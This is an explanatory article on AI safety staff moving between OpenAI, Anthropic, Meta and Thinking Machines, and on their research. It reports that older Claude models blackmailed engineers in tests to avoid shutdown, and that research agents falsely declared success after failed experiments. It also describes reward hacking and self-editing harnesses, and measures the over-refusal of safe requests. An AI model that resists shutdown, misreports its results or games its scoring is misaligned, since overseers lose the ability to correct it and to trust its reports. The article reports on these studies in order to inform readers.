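Some users, including teenagers, have killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Several families have sued, and the US Senate has held hearings. A chatbot that abruptly refuses to talk and gives a hotline number may leave a frightened person alone, but one that is warm and available all night may replace friends. If it agrees with everything, it may also confirm a delusion.

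OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gives examples of how the company wanted ChatGPT to answer. In one, a user says that talking to AIs is better than talking to real people, and the model thanks them and explains that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them. In another, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but tells them plainly that no aircraft can do this, then offers a calming exercise and suggests contacting a doctor or a crisis line.

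In the first of these replies, the chatbot also tells the user that it is there at any time and ends with a question that invites them to keep talking, so even an approved answer still has some of the problem.

OpenAI began by defining the kinds of harm and measuring them in tests and real conversations. It wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired answers, which it calls taxonomies, and checked them with outside experts. It then trained the model further, changed the product and measured again. The product changes included wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks, and moving sensitive conversations to safer models. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated the model's replies or advised on the approach.

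| Area | Weekly users showing possible signs | Fall in undesired answers in real use | Fall on hard cases, judged by clinicians | Desired answers in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, while the other two comparisons are with the GPT-5 of August 2025.

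OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, who then numbered about 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people each week. Gizmodo put the number showing signs of any of these problems at roughly three million, which matches the sum of the three percentages (0.37 per cent of 800 million). But OpenAI notes that the categories overlap, so the sum counts some people twice. On these estimates, the true total is between 1.2 million and three million.

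The estimates are fragile because such conversations are rare. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users discuss suicidal plans, and that a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag about 1,150 people, and only 13 per cent of them will be real cases. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and warns that its figures may change materially.

The improvement also calls for caution because OpenAI defined what counts as a good answer, trained the model to meet that definition and then scored the model against it. OpenAI does not give the starting rate of undesired answers in real use, so a fall of 65 per cent could mean from 10 in 100 to 3.5, or from 40 to 14. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, and they show a smaller but still substantial fall. However, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with about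 half the time for two people labelling answers by coin toss.

Vallone's name is not on the October publication, which is credited to OpenAI as a company. It covers the question she said she had led research on, but does not show which parts were hers. In May 2026, after she had left, OpenAI was still working on risks that become clear only over many messages, and called this a difficult, long-term challenge.

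### Rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024), an earlier OpenAI safety paper, lists Vallone among its ten authors, along with John Schulman and Lilian Weng.

Companies commonly train a chatbot to produce answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. The reward model learns to score answers from human ratings, so the chatbot's safety depends heavily on what the raters were told. In one experiment, some raters preferred that people at risk of self-harm be given a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting behavior learned from such ratings can mean paying people to label the data again.

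Mu and colleagues instead wrote down the desired behaviour as rules. They first assigned each kind of request a type of answer. The model was to comply with safe requests and briefly refuse requests for criminal advice. It was to give a "soft refusal" to someone who asked for a method of self-harm, acknowledging the person's emotional state but declining to provide the method.

They then split the rules into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. The method combines these probabilities into five broader grades, from "ideal" to "disallowed", and adds the weighted result to the ordinary reward:

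total reward = reward model score + (weight₁ × grade₁ + weight₂ × grade₂ + …)

The researchers normally found the weights by generating sample answers whose correct order they already knew, then adjusting the weights until the total reward ranked the answers correctly. There are so few weights that this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

They also tried setting the weights by hand, which makes for an easier example. An ideal answer got a weight of 1, an acceptable answer with stylistic flaws 1/3, an unacceptable one −1/3 and one with disallowed content −1. Suppose a distressed user asks for a method of self-harm and the chatbot produces three candidate answers. The grader gives a kind refusal a 90 per cent probability of being ideal and a 10 per cent probability of being acceptable, so the refusal's rule score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.93. It gives a scolding refusal a 100 per cent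 probability of being unacceptable, and an answer containing the method a 100 per cent probability of being disallowed. The ordinary scores below are invented, for a reward model trained to score only helpfulness.

| Answer | Ordinary score | Rule score | Total | Total with weights ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind refusal | 1.1 | 0.93 | 2.03 | 10.43 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.9 | −0.33 | 0.57 | −2.43 |
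| Gives the method | 2.0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −8.00 |

Without the rules, the dangerous answer ranks first. With the small weights, the kind refusal ranks first, but the dangerous answer still ranks above the scolding refusal. Multiplying the weights by ten corrects the order. Mu and colleagues also tested this setting and found that hand-set weights generally made the model refuse more safe requests than fitted weights did.

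In the main test, human evaluators judged how often each model avoided unsafe content and how often it answered safe requests. The model trained on human safety ratings produced no unsafe content but answered only 84.7 per cent of the safe requests. The model trained with rules avoided unsafe content 97.3 per cent of the time and answered 97.0 per cent of the safe requests. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 97.1 for the model trained with rules and 91.7 for the one trained on human ratings.

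A third model, trained only to be helpful and with no special safety data, scored 95.8, which is 1.3 points below the model trained with rules. That gap is small given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The benefit of the rules is much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, where the model trained with rules avoided unsafe content 96 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the helpful-only model.

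The largest models in the experiments were about the size of GPT-4, and the paper does not show how either company trains its models today. But its limits still matter for Vallone's later work. Mu and colleagues expected the method to suit behaviour that people can divide into clear, easily judged rules, and soft refusals came out badly until they trained on more examples of them. Emotional reliance is harder still, because a comforting reply that is fine on its own may be wrong for a user who has come back for comfort every night for a month.

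### Training for situations nobody wrote down

Four months after Vallone's move, Anthropic published a study of whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. This matters because no set of rules or examples can cover everything a user might bring up. The study lists Leike, but not Vallone, as an author.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in older Claude models. In fictional tests where the model worked as an agent with its own tools, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training answers also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

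Their best data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, looked quite unlike the test. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of it worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

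Kutasov and colleagues concluded that explaining the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. This suggests that a model trained only to satisfy a list of rules may learn the approved answers without the reasons for them. But the researchers did not test rule-based rewards, and blackmail by an agent is very different from a conversation with a lonely user.

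Anthropic has not solved the general problem either. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed only that some training carries over well.

### Safety researchers' moves between the two companies

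Vallone's move fitted an existing story in which safety researchers lose faith in OpenAI and go to Anthropic. The clearest case is Leike, who wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and within weeks joined Anthropic to continue the same research, as Fortune (2024) reported. Schulman joined Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment, but stayed only a short time.

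Less famous staff left OpenAI too. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that by August 2024 nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left over a period of months. They included Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Kirchner later co-wrote *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists a Jeff Wu at Anthropic, who is probably the same person.

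The story holds up less well for the people who led OpenAI's safety work. 金融界 lists eight who left between 2024 and 2026.

| Person | Left OpenAI | Safety role | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Co-led superalignment | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Co-led superalignment | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Advised on readiness for advanced AI | Not given |
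| Lilian Weng | November 2024 | Led safety systems | Thinking Machines |
| Andrea Vallone | End of 2025 | Led model policy | Anthropic |
| Aleksander Madry | May 2026 | Formerly led preparedness | Not given |
| Joshua Achiam | July 2026 | Formerly led mission alignment | Not given |
| Johannes Heidecke | July 2026 | Led safety systems | Not given |

Only two of the eight are known to have gone to Anthropic. Achiam wrote that he had no single reason for leaving and that it now seemed feasible to pursue the mission outside the frontier labs, which does not suggest a move to a rival one. Madry had been working on AI reasoning, not preparedness, since 2024. Two more safety and ethics leaders, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, left in the summer of 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) does not give a destination for either.

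OpenAI's repeated reorganisations explain some of these exits better than Anthropic's appeal does. The company broke up the superalignment team in 2024 and the mission alignment team in February 2026, according to a timeline in Gizmodo. Heidecke left as OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places this change in a long line of departures and disbanded teams. OpenAI defended the merger by arguing that good safety decisions require knowing what a model can do. That may be right, but the merger also leaves the head of a separate safety team with less to do.

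Researchers have also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, which hired the safety specialist Dylan Scandinaro within weeks of Vallone's arrival at Anthropic. Sam Altman said that Scandinaro "has his work cut out for him", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. Paul Christiano, a founder of alignment research, has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he will help oversee safety, though he did not come from Anthropic.

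## Andrew Tulloch and the later moves to Meta

Meta had been trying to hire Thinking Machines' researchers for months before OpenAI hired three of them in January 2026. Andrew Tulloch was the first of the lab's co-founders to join Meta, in October 2025, and by spring 2026 more of the founding team had gone to Meta than to OpenAI.

Meta was rebuilding its AI research at the time, after a lukewarm reception for its Llama 4 models. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. TNW's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) treats the recruiting as part of this reorganisation. (TNW is The Next Web's short name.)

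### The summer of 2025

Within weeks of Murati's refusal to sell the company, Mark Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees, according to *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025). WIRED reported that several of them received offers worth between $200 million and more than $1 billion over several years, but nobody accepted.

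Meta's communications director, Andy Stone, disputed this. He wrote that the company had made offers "only to a handful of people" at Thinking Machines, and that "while there was one sizeable offer, the details are off", according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025). Meta could still have approached a dozen people, since a first message from Zuckerberg need not lead to an offer. Stone's statement is harder to reconcile with WIRED's account of several enormous packages, because he acknowledged only one sizeable offer.

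The refusals are only weak evidence that Murati's staff were unusually loyal, although press coverage presented them as a triumph of loyalty. Her employees may well have stayed for her sake. Jin and Hagey describe her as known at OpenAI for her emotional intelligence and lack of ego, and her new company gave even senior researchers the title "Member of Technical Staff". But Meta had also contacted more than 100 people at OpenAI and hired at least 10 of them. If each person at Thinking Machines had the same one-in-ten chance of saying yes, and decided independently, a dozen people would all refuse about 28 per cent of the time.

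Zuckerberg's main target was Tulloch, an Australian who had spent 11 years at Meta. Zuckerberg and Wang both messaged him repeatedly. Jin and Hagey reported that his pay package could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, with top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. Stone called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any pay package depended on the share price rising.

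Tulloch had hesitated over money before. OpenAI tried to recruit him in 2016, when he was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, as Meta was then called. OpenAI was offering new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. Tulloch stayed at Facebook and didn't join OpenAI until 2023.

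### How an offer reaches $1.5 billion

A package of this size is mostly shares. Salary is the smallest part, and the employer pays the highest bonuses only for the best performance ratings. The shares usually arrive in instalments over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. Some of the shares may depend on targets, such as a certain share price. Any dollar total therefore depends on an assumption about what the shares will be worth years later.

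The terms of Tulloch's offer are not public, so these figures are invented. Suppose a researcher gets a salary of $2 million and a bonus of up to $8 million each year for six years. The company also grants shares worth $300 million at today's price, delivered in six equal yearly instalments, and another $180 million of shares at the end of the six years if the company meets its targets.

At today's share price, the whole package is worth at most $540 million. It would reach the headline figure of $1.5 billion if the share price tripled, which would take growth of about 20 per cent a year over six years.

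| Part of the package ($ million) | Price triples, full bonuses, targets met | Price unchanged, half bonuses, targets missed | The same, but the researcher leaves after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Bonuses | 48 | 24 | 4 |
| Ordinary shares | 900 | 300 | 50 |
| Shares tied to targets | 540 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,500 | 336 | 56 |

All three columns describe the same contract. The first applies only if the researcher keeps every share until the price has tripled. The amount in the last column is still very large, but it is less than 4 per cent of the headline figure.

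Even in the best case, $960 million of the total is growth in the share price, which is misleading to count as pay when comparing the offer with cash. Someone who received $480 million in cash on the first day could buy the same shares and, leaving tax aside, make the same profit if the share price tripled. That person could also quit the next day and keep the money. The package in the example is therefore worth less than $540 million in cash, and how much less depends on how likely the researcher is to stay and the company is to meet its targets.

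Stone may have had this in mind when he objected to the figure. Jin and Hagey had said that the total depended on top bonuses and an extraordinary share price, so part of the disagreement could be over how to value the offer. But Stone also said the details were wrong, and he gave no figure of his own.

### Tulloch changes his mind

Tulloch told colleagues on 10 October 2025 that he was leaving, and Thinking Machines confirmed it the next day. A spokeswoman said he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons" (Hagey and Bobrowsky, 2025, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder departs for Meta*). He left before the company was a year old. Startup employees usually have to stay a year to earn their first shares, though a co-founder's terms can differ.

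Nobody has disclosed what Meta paid Tulloch. NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* said so at the time, but later articles often confused the offer he had rejected with the one he accepted. In April 2026 TNW wrote that he had left with a package "reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years", and argued that Meta had been willing to spend more on the startup's staff individually than the roughly $1 billion it had reportedly offered for the whole company. That comparison depends on the mistaken figure. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* gave the correct history in September.

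Meta may have raised its offer in the autumn, or Tulloch may have accepted less because he had become unhappy at Thinking Machines. Companies cite "personal reasons" in both situations, so the phrase isn't evidence for either explanation.

### The moves of 2026

In February 2026, headlines reported that two more members of the founding team, Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak, had joined Meta. The longer articles from April and May that counted the departures name neither man, so their moves are less well established than the next one.

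Joshua Gross, a founding engineer who helped build Tinker, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in March. He wrote on LinkedIn that he "had a blast" shaping the product's early vision. He had worked at Meta before, and TNW reports that he now leads engineering teams there. Another early employee, Devendra Chaplot, left for Elon Musk's company xAI the same month.

Many of these people were returning to a former employer. Tulloch and Gross had worked at Meta, and Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had worked at OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, Jin and Hagey knew of two people Meta had hired from Anthropic, both of whom had previously spent years at Meta. A company already knows how good its former staff are, and they know what they are returning to.

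Counts of the departures differ. On 21 April, TNW reported that nine founding members had left, five for Meta, three for OpenAI and one for xAI. Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026), published in May, counts seven to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI. That is 13 of the 42 founding members, the total that 虎嗅网 still gave in July. The higher count is better because Business Insider states the size of the team and explains that it reviewed LinkedIn profiles and talked to four sources.

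Business Insider also mentions that Meta hired "a star AI researcher" in addition to the seven, which brings its total to at least eight. This person was presumably not on the founding team, since all 13 of its members are already accounted for.

The 13 include three co-founders: Tulloch, Zoph and Metz. They cannot include Lilian Weng, who left in July. Counting her, at least 14 of the 42 (a third) had left by the end of that month.

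These numbers contradict TNW's statement in April that Thinking Machines had "lost the majority of the team it was built around". Nine people are 21 per cent of 42, and the company had by then lost only half of its co-founders.

### Hires from Meta

Thinking Machines was recruiting from Meta at the same time. *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*, a TechCrunch article from late April 2026, reported that more of its recent research hires seemed to have come from Meta than from any other employer, based on their LinkedIn profiles. The article names six of them, and Business Insider names another, Kenny Yu.

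| Person | Work at Meta | Joined Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Soumith Chintala | 11 years; co-created PyTorch | Late 2025 |
| Andrea Madotto | Research on multimodal language models | December 2025 |
| Piotr Dollár | 11 years; research director | By April 2026 |
| James Sun | Nearly nine years; training of language models | By April 2026 |
| Weiyao Wang | Eight years; systems that interpret images and other data | April 2026 |
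| Kenneth Li | 10 months | April 2026 |
| Kenny Yu | TBD Lab, the small team at the centre of Meta's AI work | By May 2026 |

Chintala, who became chief technology officer on the day Murati fired Zoph, is the best known of them. Dollár, another major hire, co-wrote the paper on Segment Anything, a model that picks out the separate objects in a picture. Dollár, Madotto and Wang have all worked on images or on models that combine several kinds of data, which is experience needed to build the multimodal systems Murati promised in 2025.

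Yu's move was awkward for Meta because he came from TBD Lab, the team Meta had set up for its strongest researchers and where Tulloch worked. Meta was losing people from that team to the startup it had been recruiting from.

Meta had also given its researchers reasons to leave. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its fundamental research lab, FAIR, and its AI infrastructure units. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for 12 years, left the following month after the company asked him to report to Wang. LeCun told the Financial Times in January that "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave". None of the seven has said publicly that they left because of these events, but Chintala and Madotto both changed jobs within weeks of them.

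By May 2026 the exchange with Meta was about even, with at least eight people having left Thinking Machines for Meta and at least seven having moved the other way. The comparison is rough because Business Insider tried to count everyone who had left the founding team, while the seven hires are only those reporters mentioned. Thinking Machines may well have hired more people from Meta than it lost. But losing eight people matters far more to a startup than losing seven does to Meta, and someone like Gross took with him a detailed knowledge of how Tinker works that a newcomer needs months to acquire.

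Thinking Machines kept growing overall, from about 50 employees in August 2025 to about 140 in late April 2026 and more than 150 in May. Some of the other hires came from Apple and Microsoft, and Neal Wu had been a founding member of the coding startup Cognition. Carina Hong, who runs the AI mathematics company Axiom Math, told Business Insider that Thinking Machines had tried harder than any other company to poach her researchers.

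Thirteen of the 42 people on the founding team had left, and the remaining 29 made up less than a fifth of the staff in May. The team's share fell mostly because of hiring. If all 42 had stayed, they would still have made up only about a quarter of the company.

### Tulloch leaves Meta

Tulloch stayed at Meta for 11 months. On 9 September 2026 he told colleagues that he was leaving, one day after the company launched Muse, an AI agent that can send emails and shop online for its users. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had delayed his departure until the launch, but could not establish why he was leaving. Under a contract like the example above, he would have given up at least five-sixths of his shares.

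The Wall Street Journal reported the next day that Tulloch was joining Anthropic. InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) describes the job as making model training more efficient and improving how models handle users' requests. When TNW covered the move, neither company had confirmed it, and Tulloch's website still listed him at Meta.

凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) notes that Zoph and Metz had also just changed employers. None of the three co-founders whom Meta and OpenAI recruited from Murati had stayed a full year in the new job. Meta had found a replacement of sorts in Metz, who joined from OpenAI about two weeks before Tulloch announced he was leaving.

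## Lilian Weng: back to OpenAI in July 2026

On 27 July 2026, Lilian Weng told her colleagues at Thinking Machines that she was leaving because of her health. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines, after Tulloch, Zoph and Metz, and the only one of the four to explain the decision publicly at any length.

Outlets disagree about how quickly Weng moved to OpenAI. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* gives two days in its headline, but its text reports that she resigned on a Tuesday and that OpenAI confirmed the hire on the Wednesday. 虎嗅网's headline gives 24 hours.

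Weng posted her letter on X at noon in San Francisco on Monday 27 July, according to the time encoded in the post's ID number. 虎嗅网 reported that Tuesday was her last working day. 中财网's *OpenAI重聘AI安全专家加速递归自我改进研究* (2026) carried OpenAI's confirmation early on 30 July in China, which was Wednesday afternoon in San Francisco. That was two days after the letter and one day after her last working day.

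### What Weng said

Weng wrote that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life. She did not name a diagnosis. In passages The Next Web quotes, she wrote that the "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically".

She had tried to take sick leave while her colleagues were rushing to finish Inkling, the company's first open-weight model, but felt guilty about stopping. She also considered a smaller job at Thinking Machines, but 虎嗅网 reports that she decided it would not suit her because she feels she is failing at any work she can't give her full energy. She still loved AI and wanted her next role to be something other than co-founder, with more predictable work and clearer limits.

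Weng closed with "The future worth building is human", which is also the title of Thinking Machines' mission statement. The statement gives the company's aim as AI that "extends human will and judgment". Murati replied that the company would miss Weng and that she was glad Weng was putting her health first.

### Does the new job fit the reason?

The Next Web doubts that OpenAI offers the calmer life Weng wanted. Her new field, recursive self-improvement, is among the most competitive in AI, and some AI teams in Silicon Valley work from 9am to 9pm, six days a week. Neither her hours at OpenAI nor the size of her team is public.

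But Weng never said she wanted to leave AI research. A co-founder also has to recruit staff, deal with investors and worry about whether the company will survive, most of which a research leader at a large company can leave to others. Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*, accepts this explanation and describes the new job as a specialised role with clearer boundaries.

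Why a narrower job would suit her at OpenAI is less clear, since she had ruled one out at Thinking Machines. Perhaps starting a limited job elsewhere is easier than cutting back at a company you founded, where everyone remembers how much you used to do. That is a guess, but it fits what she wrote about feeling guilty.

Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) is less sympathetic. It opens with Weng's exit and contrasts today's AI founders with earlier ones, who were known for enduring a lot before abandoning their staff and investors. Weng is a poor example of a founder who gives up easily. By her own account she kept working through months of illness, and she resigned only after the company released its model.

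The Next Web also describes a pattern of AI leaders stepping back for health reasons, though three people in different circumstances are weak evidence of one. Its other examples are Fidji Simo, who had announced the January hires and gave up a top role at OpenAI in July after a chronic illness flared up, and Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, who moved to an advisory role after a diagnosis of Lyme disease.

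### What OpenAI hired her to do

中财网 reports that OpenAI said Weng would lead a high-level team to speed up its internal research, especially on recursive self-improvement. 虎嗅网 describes the job a little more broadly, as supporting work across the research organisation, including recursive self-improvement.

Weng first joined OpenAI around 2018 and worked on Dactyl, a robot hand that learned in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube. She led applied research from 2021, and after the release of GPT-4 she brought OpenAI's safety work together in a Safety Systems team that grew to more than 80 people. When she left in November 2024, she said it was time to explore something new and did not criticise the company. Unlike Leike and Vallone, she has since returned.

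She was also interested in the new field before she took the job. On 4 July, 23 days before she resigned, she published a long essay about it on her personal blog.

### How AI could improve AI

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to design, train and evaluate its successors. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), Weng traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines. The Information defines it as the point when an AI could develop the next generation without human researchers. Weng's broader definition also includes a model that improves how people train and deploy its successor, so the process can begin long before human researchers become unnecessary.

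Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to be better at fixing software bugs. The current model reads records of its own failed attempts and suggests a change to the training data. It writes the code for an experiment, trains a small test model and compares the results with those of the old method. If the change helps, the laboratory uses it in the next large training run. The process is recursive because the new model then suggests further changes and, being better at the work, may find improvements that the old one missed.

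A language model cannot do any of this by itself, because it only produces text. It needs a harness, the software around the model that lets it use tools, stores its work and checks its results. Coding products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are built around harnesses.

Weng describes three common features of their design. The harness runs the model in a loop of planning, acting, checking the result and trying again until it reaches the goal. It keeps long-term records in ordinary files, because the logs of a long project soon exceed what a model can read at once. It can also start several copies of the model to test different ideas at the same time.

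Weng expects self-improvement to begin with the harness rather than with a model directly rewriting its own weights. A harness is ordinary code, which a model can already edit and test. Better harnesses would make it easier to automate research on the models themselves. Eventually models may take over many of the harness's functions, much as they made many old prompting tricks unnecessary.

### Improving the improver

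One of her examples is the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with an "improver", a short program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, then asks a language model for a better version. The researchers applied the improver to its own code:

new improver = old improver (average score, old improver; language model)

The old improver appears twice because it is both the program doing the work and the code it is working on. The average score measures how well an improver does across a set of other tasks.

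For example, an improver might use the model to generate one revision and return it, with an average score of 60. When run on its own code, it might produce a version that generates five revisions and returns the best, with an average of 68. That version can then work on its own code. In the actual experiments, the improvers discovered several established search methods this way.

The average score rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Weng concludes that a recursive loop also needs a model capable enough to improve the mechanism.

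A good harness can still make a fixed model perform much better. In the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent repeatedly edited its own harness, and the researchers kept the versions that performed well. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent with the same underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The result is a useful measure of the harness's contribution, but much stronger models have since replaced that model, so the score is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

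### Who marks the work

Any such loop depends on its scoring. A model that has to pass a set of tests may learn to pass them without getting better at the task, a problem known as reward hacking.

Self-Harness, a 2026 system that Weng describes, guards against this by keeping some tasks back. The model studies its failures and proposes small changes to its harness, and the system accepts a change only if performance does not fall on either the tasks the model has studied or the ones held back. The numbers here are invented:

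| Version | Studied tasks passed (of 100) | Held-back tasks passed (of 50) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current harness | 60 | 30 | |
| Change A | 70 | 26 | Rejected |
| Change B | 63 | 31 | Accepted |

Change A looks better on the studied tasks, but it has probably just fitted the harness to them.

Weng is still uneasy about this kind of system. She compares a harness to a computer's operating system, which controls what other programs may do, and worries about letting a program edit the thing that restricts it. She proposes keeping the scoring and permissions outside the loop and having humans review important decisions. This is close to her old safety work. It would be a sensible condition for the research she now leads, but OpenAI has not said whether her team works this way.

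Research is also much harder to score than code. No quick test can show whether a question was worth asking, or whether an odd result deserves another month of work. Weng cites an experiment by Trehan and Chopra, published in January 2026, in which human experts picked four research ideas for AI agents to turn into papers. The agents completed only one. Among other problems, they declared success after failed experiments and switched to easier methods when the planned ones became difficult. Weng wants people to stay involved but "move up the stack" and supervise at a higher level.

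Others object to the aim itself. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor who calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

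### OpenAI's targets

In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had internal goals of building an automated research assistant, which he called an intern, by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might not reach them. Weng returned about a month before the first deadline and about 20 months before the second, so she can have had little influence on the first goal.

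On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published a report on how its own researchers use AI, along with an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both discuss recursive self-improvement, according to the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). A chart in the report shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August.

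The August figure of $600 a day comes to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, has said that researchers will soon spend as much on Codex as the company spends on hiring them, according to The Information. Spending in August was still below that level, since $150,000 is less than the salary alone that OpenAI offered new recruits in 2016.

Spending is a poor measure of whether OpenAI has built its research assistant. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost more to run, spending would have gone up even if the researchers gave it no extra work. The chart shows that researchers were using AI far more heavily than in February, but not how much of a research project the AI could handle without them. There is no agreed test for an AI intern, so OpenAI can largely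 decide for itself whether it met the September goal.

### How this differed from January

There is no public evidence of a dispute between Weng and Murati. In January, Murati announced Zoph's exit without thanking him, and the two sides soon contradicted each other through memos and anonymous sources, in what Kahn and Goldman called a "cutthroat struggle for AI talent". In July, Weng gave a personal reason for leaving and Murati publicly accepted it. Farewell letters are usually polite, so this doesn't prove that the two agreed about the company's direction.

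OpenAI hired Weng for research, whereas it had put the January group under its head of products and soon had Zoph selling to businesses.

She also left at a less damaging time than Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, who left before the company had a model of its own. Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weights model, on 15 July, 12 days before her letter (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*).

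Her exit still reduced the original six to two:

| Co-founder | Left Thinking Machines | First move | Later move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta | Anthropic (reported) |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |
| John Schulman | Still there | | |
| Mira Murati | Still there | | |

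All four exits came within ten months. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Murati or Schulman had left, so the count was still two.

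## Why they left: pay, vesting, computing power, direction and control

Of the people who left, only Weng has explained her reasons at length, so the other explanations come mainly from journalists, recruiters and unnamed former colleagues.

| Case | Reason the person gave | Reasons others have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, to OpenAI | Unhappiness with the company's direction, reportedly, in a private meeting | Pay; a wish to build products |
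| Guy, to OpenAI, and O'Connell | None | Pay |
| Vallone, to Anthropic | None | An "impossible" task at OpenAI |
| Tulloch, Gross and others, to Meta | "Personal reasons" (Tulloch) | Pay; vesting |
| Weng, to OpenAI | Her health and a wish for a narrower job | None |

### What the law allows

OpenAI could hire the January group at once because California, where both companies are based, does not enforce non-compete clauses. These clauses bar employees from working for a competitor for some time after they leave, often a year. California has treated nearly all of them as void since 1872, now under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code. Since 2024 it has also applied this rule to contracts signed elsewhere.

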